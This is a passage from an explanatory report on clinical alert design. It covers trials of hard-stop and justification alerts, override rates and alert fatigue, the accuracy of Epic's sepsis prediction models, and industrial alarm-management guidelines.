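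The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were as desired after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the block group. In the other group, they were as desired in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) that would have triggered an alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

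The university's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. The board stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months because four patients in the block group had not received a necessary drug on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited one and three days for warfarin. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

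The trial's main measure could not distinguish these failures from successes. A doctor who forgot about a blocked order did not reorder it within ten minutes, so the trial would normally have counted the response as desired. The measure may also have been unfair to the control group, because a pharmacist could phone after ten minutes and still persuade the doctor to change the prescription.

### What the rule left out

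Some patients may need both drugs. A person with HIV, for example, may need the antibiotic to treat *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and warfarin to treat a clot in the leg. The doctor can reduce the risk of bleeding by lowering the warfarin dose and testing the patient's blood more often. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 of its patients a year received both drugs, sometimes with good reason.

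The rule used little of this context. It did not include how serious the infection was, whether another antibiotic would work or what the latest clotting test showed. It made an exception for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but a doctor treating an active infection, which is usually more urgent, had to phone the pharmacy.

The wording also caused difficulty because the only instruction for a doctor ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first, which was no help if the patient needed both. Warfarin accounted for two of the four delays. It also accounted for 78 of the 83 orders that clinicians in the block group repeated within ten minutes, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, or nearly four alerts each, perhaps because hospital doctors often order warfarin one day at a time.

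International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that Strom thought the delays probably occurred because prescribers got distracted and never made the call. With a hard stop, this lapse leaves the patient without the drug, whereas a prescriber who dismisses a soft stop and then forgets about it has still placed the order.

### Did the block prevent more harm than it caused?

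In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the delays in giving the antibiotic were especially worrying. The antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and he considered delaying their treatment more dangerous than the interaction with warfarin.

Strom and Schinnar leave open whether the block did more good than harm. To find out, researchers would have had to check the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs and count those who bled.

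A rough calculation shows how the answer depends on that count. The block delayed needed treatment for four of 52 patients, or about 8%. Suppose it also kept 44% of patients from taking the combination, the gap between the two groups' rates of desired responses. If one delay in ten caused serious harm, the block would prevent more serious harm than it caused only if the combination seriously harmed more than about 2% of the patients who took it. With only four delays, the true rate of delays could be much higher or lower than 8%, and the 44% is based on alerts rather than patients.

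The hospitals abandoned the block and kept the pharmacists' phone calls. A pharmacist can ask why the patient needs both drugs and take the answer into account, which the software could not do. Because the trial compared a rigid rule with a person who could use context, it does not show how the block would have performed against an ordinary soft stop.

### An alert that only demands a response

The same group tested a milder alert for another dangerous pair, warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also increase the risk of bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with the passive alert supplied with the hospital's software. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the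 passive ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Having to answer an alert evidently did not make clinicians more likely to heed it. The two trials involved different drugs and control groups, so they cannot show exactly how hard an alert must be to override before it changes a decision. But the near hard stop required a phone call in most cases, while the milder alert required only an on-screen response.

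### Reasons that colleagues can read

Writing a reason takes less time than calling a pharmacist, but it may still influence doctors who care what their colleagues think. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested this idea with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for an acute respiratory infection, some had to type a justification that then appeared in the patient's record, though they could still prescribe whatever they liked.

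Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the justification prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that received only education. The reduction with the prompt was 7 percentage points larger. Another group received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after all the interventions ended, only the clinicians who got these emails were still doing better than the control group. The prompt seems to have worked mainly while clinicians were still seeing it.

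Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, used a similar prompt in 60 practices in and around Chicago. Pop-ups warned clinicians about unnecessary prostate and urine tests in older patients and asked those who continued to give a reason. The software displayed the reason under the heading "Testing Justification". If clinicians left the box empty, the software recorded that they had given no justification.

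After 18 months, annual prostate testing was 8.7 tests per 100 men lower than expected from the trend in the control group, which received only education. Urine tests without a recorded reason fell by 5.5 per 100 women tested. Some of this fall may reflect better record-keeping, because clinicians could keep a test out of the count by recording a symptom. The total number of urine tests fell only slightly.

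A third pop-up warned against treating diabetes too aggressively in patients aged 75 or over, whose blood sugar can fall dangerously low. It did not prompt doctors for a written reason, and overtreatment fell by only 1.4 per 100 patients. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about one more in 200 had very high readings with the intervention. Emergency visits for high blood sugar did not increase, and the numbers were small, but some doctors may have applied generally sound advice too strongly.

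Requiring written justification has not worked in every trial. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (2022) covers 22,616 patients with acute pain who had not been taking opioids. Doctors prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group where they had to justify the prescription, a difference that could be due to chance. Emails comparing doctors with their colleagues reduced the rate to 2.6%, and the two methods together reduced it to 1.9%. Opioid prescribing was already rare in these practices, so the justification prompt had fewer doubtful prescriptions to prevent.

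None of these trials compared otherwise identical pop-ups with and without a prompt for a written reason. Persell and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Ho and colleagues in which plain pop-ups stating the guidelines did not significantly reduce overuse. The comparison suggests that accountability may matter, but Persell's pop-ups also emphasised the harms of testing and told doctors that most of their colleagues rarely ordered the prostate test.

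A context-aware version could ask for reasons only when the risk is high. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a trial protocol, describes software that estimates each patient's overdose risk. Doctors have to justify certain opioid prescriptions, such as a high dose or an opioid combined with a benzodiazepine sedative, only if the patient is at elevated risk.

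### Interruption compared with a passive message

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compares alert formats more cleanly. At neurology clinics in Tennessee, a statistical model flagged visits by patients whose estimated risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2%. The software randomly gave the clinician either a pop-up or a line in the patient summary that opened the same message when the clinician pointed to it, both of which were easy to ignore.

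Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 with the passive message. The difference in recorded assessments was smaller, 22% compared with 4%, because clinicians who decided on an assessment after a pop-up recorded one only about half the time. In the previous year, without either alert, they had recorded assessments for 8% of similar patients, so the passive message may not have increased assessments at all.

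The model helped limit interruptions by flagging only 8% of visits. A pop-up at every visit might have produced a much weaker response. The trial could not show whether the assessments prevented suicide attempts, because researchers found no attempts or recorded suicidal thoughts in either group during the following 30 days.

Repeated reminders can also change prescribing without blocking it. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* describes a trial with 201 doctors and 1,146 older patients taking sedatives or other risky medicines. One version of the software prompted doctors to discuss the risks at a first visit and later reminded them to reduce the medicine. These doctors were 40% more likely than those giving usual care to stop or reduce at least one such medicine, and serious adverse events did not increase.

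### What reviews of hard stops have found

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. Only four compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

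Some users found ways around the blocks. In one study, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy form because it would not let them continue until they had stated the purpose of treatment. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. False data can make a block more dangerous than a dismissed warning, because it stays in the record and may mislead the next doctor.

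Evidence on harm is also lacking for prescribing alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported this improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Only three of the randomised trials, including the Philadelphia trial, reported patient outcomes. None of the 13 tested a purely passive alert.

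### Hazards that suit a hard stop

A hard stop is easiest to defend when the blocked action would almost certainly cause harm, legitimate exceptions are rare, and the patient can safely wait while the clinician calls someone. Strom gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Even if the record wrongly lists a patient as pregnant, her acne treatment can wait until someone corrects the error.

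A block can also make sense when the harm it prevents is small, if waiting does even less harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors made the call for only 3% of the blocked orders, and the system avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years. That figure excludes the time doctors spent on the phone.

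| Order | Can it be right for the patient? | Harm from waiting | Suitable for a hard stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin during pregnancy | Almost never | Little | Yes |
| Repeat of a recent laboratory test | Sometimes | Usually little | Yes, except in urgent cases |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Sometimes | Possibly severe | No |
| Antibiotic related to one on the allergy list | Often | Severe in some infections | No, unless the past reaction was severe and another drug would work |

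The same hazard may call for different alerts at different levels of severity. Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, studied a children's intensive care unit that introduced tiered dose limits, with soft stops for some doses and hard stops for others. Alerts increased and prescribing errors fell, although the study compared only the periods before and after the change.

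Hospitals also need to agree on what makes an alert successful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents, while clinicians wanted it to improve care. A block that reliably stops orders meets the administrators' standard even if those orders should have gone through.

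### What an emergency bypass must provide

Even a well-chosen hard stop will sometimes block an urgent treatment. The Philadelphia delays suggest that a bypass should let the clinician release at least the first dose immediately, without waiting for somebody to answer the phone, and that the alert should explain how to use the bypass for every drug the rule can block. The trial did not test these features.

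The bypass should also work when a busy doctor forgets to make a call. If a clinician leaves a blocked order unfinished, the order should stay visible in the patient's record, and the software should notify a pharmacist, who can then call the clinician.

An easy bypass can turn a hard stop back into a soft one, so hospitals need to record and review each use. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 583 reported medication events from 2013 and 2014 that involved various kinds of override. The events came most often from general medical and surgical wards, not from emergency departments and intensive care units, where staff might have more reason to override. Only two events harmed a patient, but staff do not report every event. If reviewers find that most uses of a bypass were justified, the hospital should give the rule more information about the patient or make it a soft stop.

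## Hospital records of how often alerts are rejected, and why

Hospital software logs its alerts, recording the rule that produced each one, the patient, the user, the time and what the user clicked. If the user had to give a reason, the log also includes the option they picked and any comment they typed. Logs cover millions of decisions in ordinary care, far more than any experiment. However, they do not show whether the user read the alert, and they usually record nothing after the window closes.

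In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. They call it a hard stop because doctors had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it, although nobody else had to approve the decision. The alert appeared 1,243 times in 15 primary care clinics, always when the doctor opened the patient's record. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. They signed only about a third of the recommended orders they placed through the alert.

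In a randomised trial of the alert, 49.9% of patients received a recommended action if their doctor could see it, compared with 34.6% if it ran silently. Blood pressure also fell further in the first group. The alert's log alone would suggest that it mostly failed, but some doctors had probably read the advice, dismissed the window and later ordered the treatment in their usual way. The most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible before changing a prescription.

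The log can also record a mistake as a success. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug through the alert by accident. One patient found a blood pressure medicine on their medication list that they had never taken.

The reasons users select are also weak evidence of why they reject alerts. In the Alabama allergy records described earlier, prescribers chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides and "Chart Review: No action" for 29%. They reported wrong allergy information in only about 0.5% of overrides, although in half of all alerts the patient had received the drug since staff recorded the allergy. Physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

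### How often prescribers override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor estimate of the rate at any one hospital. The share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five studies examined what happened to patients.

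An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), collected 23 studies of overridden medication alerts and whether the overrides were appropriate. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, had compared the prescribers' reasons with guidelines and patients' charts. They judged 63% to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 14% to 57% for alerts about medicines that can be unsuitable for older people, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

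The largest studies of allergy alerts support prescribers' decisions to override them. PSNet (2019) summarises an analysis by Slight and colleagues of more than 150,000 of these alerts in one American health system. Clinicians overrode about four in five, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate.

The results for drug interactions are harder to interpret. In two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, both using records from 2009 to 2011, prescribers overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers approved 68% of the overrides in one study and 12% in the other. The alerts, the patients or the reviewers' standards may have differed. For example, a reviewer who accepts "will monitor" as a good reason will approve more overrides than one who checks whether anyone monitored the patient.

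Reviewers within each study agreed closely with one another, unlike those in the Seoul study described earlier. Their agreement shows that they applied the same criteria consistently, but not that those criteria identified the best decisions for patients.

### Three wards with the same override rate

An invented example shows how little an override rate reveals by itself. Three wards each receive 1,000 alerts, and doctors on each ward override 900 of them:

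| | True alerts | True alerts heeded | True alerts overridden | False alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ward B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Ward C | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

Doctors on ward A judge every alert correctly. Doctors on ward B miss no real danger, but the alerts are so poor that the doctors also change 90 sound orders unnecessarily. On ward C, half of the alerts are true, but doctors heed only a tenth of the true alerts and a tenth of the false ones, as they would if they clicked at random.

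A hospital that saw only the 90% override rate might respond the same way on all three wards, perhaps by removing alerts. That would help on ward B, but on ward C, where the problem is that nobody is reading the alerts, it could remove hundreds of useful warnings.

### How to measure alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a measure of alert fatigue, although doctors on wards A and B need not be fatigued. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how 22 systematic reviews measured fatigue. Only one review defined fatigue in a way that would let a researcher determine whether it was present, and that review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

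Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This definition would distinguish the three wards. Doctors on ward A would show no fatigue, because they still respond appropriately to every alert. Doctors on ward C would show it only if they had once responded appropriately more often. If they had always ignored true alerts, the cause might be poorly worded alerts or a lack of training.

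They also suggest comparing types of alert. Fatigue is a likely explanation if people override every type at a similar rate, but if they override one type much more than another, they may be judging its relevance, rightly or wrongly.

The Alabama records give mixed results on this test. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, and 98.8% when no earlier dose was recorded. Unless earlier doses were missing from the record, most overrides in patients with no recorded dose cannot be explained by knowledge that the patient tolerated the drug. The similar rates suggest that prescribers overrode these alerts out of habit. But users at the same hospital overrode only about 81% of interruptive alerts overall, so they did not dismiss all alerts equally.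 They may have learned that allergy alerts in particular were rarely worth reading.

The proposed measure would be expensive, because experts would have to judge samples of responses repeatedly. A hospital that has run the same alerts for ten years has no baseline from before clinicians got used to them. Newton and colleagues also object that fatigue is a state of mind, so researchers should ask clinicians about it as well as measure what they do. Some of the junior doctors in their study said an error or a change of role had made them attentive again, until the old habit returned. A measure that detects only a sustained fall could miss this cycle.

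### Overload or growing used to an alert

Alert fatigue has two main proposed causes, with different remedies. If people receive more information than they can sort through, hospitals should remove uninformative alerts. If people grow used to an alert after seeing it for months, hospitals should retire old alerts or change how they look.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

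The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%, while the rest accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a 10% lower chance of acceptance.

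The number of patients and visits made no clear difference to how responsive clinicians were, which suggests that the reminders themselves mattered more than workload.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time to test whether clinicians grew used to alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

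These results favour the overload explanation, but not decisively. An ignored reminder may reappear at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians overrode a repeated reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden it at first, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which the overload explanation does not predict.

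Six new reminders are also a small test of the other explanation. The clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year and may have grown used to the format before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both explanations may hold, depending on the alert.

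The study also measured acceptance without judging whether it was appropriate. If a clinician dismisses a repeated reminder because the patient has already refused the vaccine, the clinician is not necessarily fatigued.

### Removing alerts about drugs the patient has tolerated

If overload is a large part of the problem, filtering alerts by context is a logical remedy. In the Alabama records, a filter could suppress 70% of allergy alerts if it treated any earlier dose of the drug as evidence of tolerance, or 52% if it counted only doses given after staff recorded the allergy. In 56% of all alerts, the patient received the drug again after 2023, which further suggests that they tolerated it.

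Because a past dose does not prove tolerance, some of these alerts may have been correct. Masud and colleagues did not count the correct ones, but their figures allow a partial estimate. Prescribers accepted 1,074 of the 101,492 alerts, and 718 of the accepted alerts were for a drug the patient had received before. Filtering out all alerts for previously received drugs would therefore have removed two-thirds of those that prescribers accepted.

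Many of those 718 may have been false alarms that led a prescriber to avoid a safe drug, in which case removing them would have helped. Others may have warned of a reaction to the earlier dose. Researchers would have to read the charts to tell them apart. The narrower filter is safer in principle, but it would still have suppressed 52,776 alerts in a year. If one in 1,000 of those was true, it would have hidden about 53 warnings of real danger.

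Better use of the record might reduce this number. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes a prototype called HELIOT that combines written descriptions of past reactions with information about tolerance and each medicine's ingredients. It outperformed ordinary rules, but only on invented patient records. Software could also propose corrections to the allergy list, which would prevent repeated false alerts, but a wrong correction could affect every later prescription.

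The override rate can fall after filtering even if people pay no more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. If the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, also 86%, without changing their behaviour. To show that attention had improved, a hospital would need to compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the change.

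### When past use is less reassuring

Prescribers sometimes make this distinction between new and familiar drugs themselves. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied alerts based on patients' genes at Sanford Health, an American hospital network. Some people inherit a variant of the gene CYP2C9 that slows the breakdown of several anti-inflammatory painkillers, including ibuprofen, so the drug can build up in their blood and increase the risk of side effects. The alert warned prescribers and offered naproxen, which does not carry the same genetic risk.

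Massmann and colleagues counted a response as an override if the prescriber continued with the drug at the same dose. Their counts give very different rates for patients who had and had not received such drugs before:

| Earlier prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,412 | 845 | 60% |
| No | 949 | 37 | 4% |

The 60% and 40% contrasted in the paper's abstract are the shares of overrides and acceptances among patients with an earlier prescription. The difference between the two groups of patients is much larger, and it remained after adjustment for the type of clinic, the genetic result and whether the order came from a standard set.

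Recent use mattered most. Prescribers overrode about 75% of alerts when the last prescription was less than 409 days old and 29% when it was older. The researchers chose the 409-day cutoff because it best separated overridden alerts from the rest in their own data, so the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

Unlike the Alabama prescribers, these clinicians clearly varied their responses by patient. Their overrides look like judgement, though it may not always have been sound. An earlier dose without a reaction is good evidence against many allergies, but it is weaker evidence of safety here, because serious harm from these painkillers, such as bleeding in the stomach, becomes more likely with long use at high doses. A filter that silenced the alert for everyone with an earlier prescription would silence it for the patients with the greatest exposure.

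Massmann and colleagues suggest limiting alerts according to how recently the patient took such a drug. A hospital would first need to know whether long-term users with the gene variant bleed more often. The study measured prescribers' responses rather than bleeding. A more cautious design could stop repeating the full warning for long-term users but still prompt periodic dose reviews.

The 63% overall acceptance rate probably overstates the alert's effect. The researchers counted an order for another type of painkiller, such as an opioid, as acceptance, but many standard order sets already included an opioid, so the prescriber might have ordered it anyway. In the blood pressure trial, by contrast, the log missed decisions that the alert had influenced.

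### Alerts at the wrong level, or for the wrong person

Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity, so that only the most dangerous orders cause a serious interruption. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a specialist hospital that used three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders.

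The reminders made up 42% of all alerts but produced only about 1% of the successful interceptions. Removing them would greatly reduce alerts and lose few interceptions, although some of those might matter. The figures do not show that stronger alerts would have led doctors to heed the reminders with good reason, because the hospital had assigned different kinds of problem to each alert level. Doctors may have ignored the reminders because most were unimportant.

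Another option is to send an alert to whoever can best deal with it. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a review of studies published between 2007 and 2017, considers sending some alerts to pharmacists as well as grading them by risk. Redirecting alerts could help in cases like those in the blood pressure trial, where some doctors wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure, or that they were not the patient's regular doctor.

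Poor routing can produce a very large number of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, excluding those about allergies and drug interactions, at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Over six months in 2023, 11 of these alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

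The worst of these alerts asked users to confirm the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared about 303,000 times, and users took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians shared this task, and the alert appeared if a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Other alerts, such as those about discharge planning, existed mainly to meet regulations. Closer attention from doctors or nurses would not have fixed these problems.

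An alert can also start to malfunction when nobody has changed its code. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in its logic. The rise came around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and the alert's rules no longer matched how staff worked. Anyone who saw only the override rate might have blamed alert fatigue.

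An alert may be useful even when staff override it most of the time. Nurses took no action on 98% of alerts about suicidal thoughts, partly because an old diagnosis of depression could trigger one, but they acted on the other 2%, about 2,700 alerts in six months. Al Wahsh and colleagues therefore combined the logs with an expert panel's views, and interviewed staff about an alert that the panel did not recognise.

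### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Statistical models can use far more context than a fixed rule, but they can also produce many false alerts. The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often rate such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in 2021 researchers tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found 0.63. The model produced alerts for nearly one patient in five but missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's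 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay.

Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and one of the signs it used was an order for antibiotics. Such a model can perform well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

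Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model. TechTarget reported in 2026 that a meta-analysis of independent tests of Epic's tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in about 227,000 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

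| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis, largely because of the problem with rare hazards described earlier. The model also updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts and test the model locally, since the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites.

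The number of false alerts depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model silently on about 198,000 visits in Massachusetts. There were 5,832 sepsis cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. Under the first definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

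The second version has only partly replaced the first. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Neither validation of the second version measured how often clinicians overrode its alerts or whether patients fared better, so its greater accuracy has not yet been shown to make patients safer.

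### The harm that logs leave out

Researchers must follow patients after an alert to connect an override with harm, but they rarely do. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from medicines, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite one intensive care study that linked such overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm.

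That figure does not mean that heeding the alerts would have prevented five-sixths of the harm. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the order is dangerous or the patient is frail, and such patients may come to harm whatever the doctor does. Reviewers may also judge an override more harshly when the chart shows that the patient was harmed. Hiding the outcome from reviewers would remove only the second problem.

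Logs are even less informative about missed dangers. If the software fails to detect a hazard, it shows no alert and logs nothing. A filter that suppresses alerts leaves the same gap unless it records them, as the silent version of AI Consult did in Nairobi. With such a record, a hospital could check whether patients later suffered the reactions described in the suppressed alerts.

Accepting an alert can also cause harm that goes unrecorded. When the painkiller alert at Sanford Health appeared for a patient with no earlier prescription, the most common response by far was to cancel the drug and order nothing else. These responses are logged as acceptances, but the log does not show how many of the patients still needed a painkiller and went without one.

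## Studies in control rooms, mines and other industrial work

Process plants log their alarms much as hospitals log their alerts, but plant engineers also have numerical guidelines for how many alarms one person should receive. These come mainly from EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and its latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard for process industries such as oil refining and chemicals.

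### How many alarms an operator can handle

A plant's control system raises an alarm when a reading passes a set limit, and may also raise one when equipment begins to fail. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), drawing on the two documents, defines an alarm as indicating a problem that the operator must act on. By this definition, a message that needs no action is not an alarm, so many hospital alerts would not qualify.

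An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

In an alarm flood, every alarm may be true, unlike the false alerts that trouble hospitals. If a feed pump stops, for example, the flow falls, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each change sets off its own alarm. The operator has to find the one alarm that explains the rest while new ones keep arriving.

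Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets for each operator, along with the levels at which a plant should act:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Up to about 5% | Over 20% |
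| Alarms that stay on for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 5 |

ABB, another supplier, quotes stricter figures from EEMUA 191: less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

Plants need a separate measure for alarm floods because an average can hide them. An operator who receives 144 alarms in a day averages one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes. The measure of the ten most frequent alarms would also be useful in hospitals. At Mayo Clinic, it would have pointed to the 11 alerts that produced nearly half of the overrides examined.

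All these figures measure the operator's workload, and a plant could meet every target by deleting alarms that operators need. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting the number of alarms to about a tenth, and that companies struggle to do this while preserving operators' situation awareness.

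### Silencing alarms that mean nothing in the current state

Engineers usually begin with rationalisation, a review of which alarms the plant needs and how urgent each one is. The most common method of judging urgency combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond, according to a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2022). A moderate hazard that leaves two minutes to act may therefore rank above a worse one that leaves two hours. Hospitals, by contrast, usually grade drug alerts by severity alone.

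A fixed limit can still produce useless alarms because equipment has different normal readings when it is starting up, running or switched off. For example, a pump that is off for maintenance may trigger a low-flow alarm. State-based alarming addresses this by changing the alarm settings to suit what the equipment is doing.

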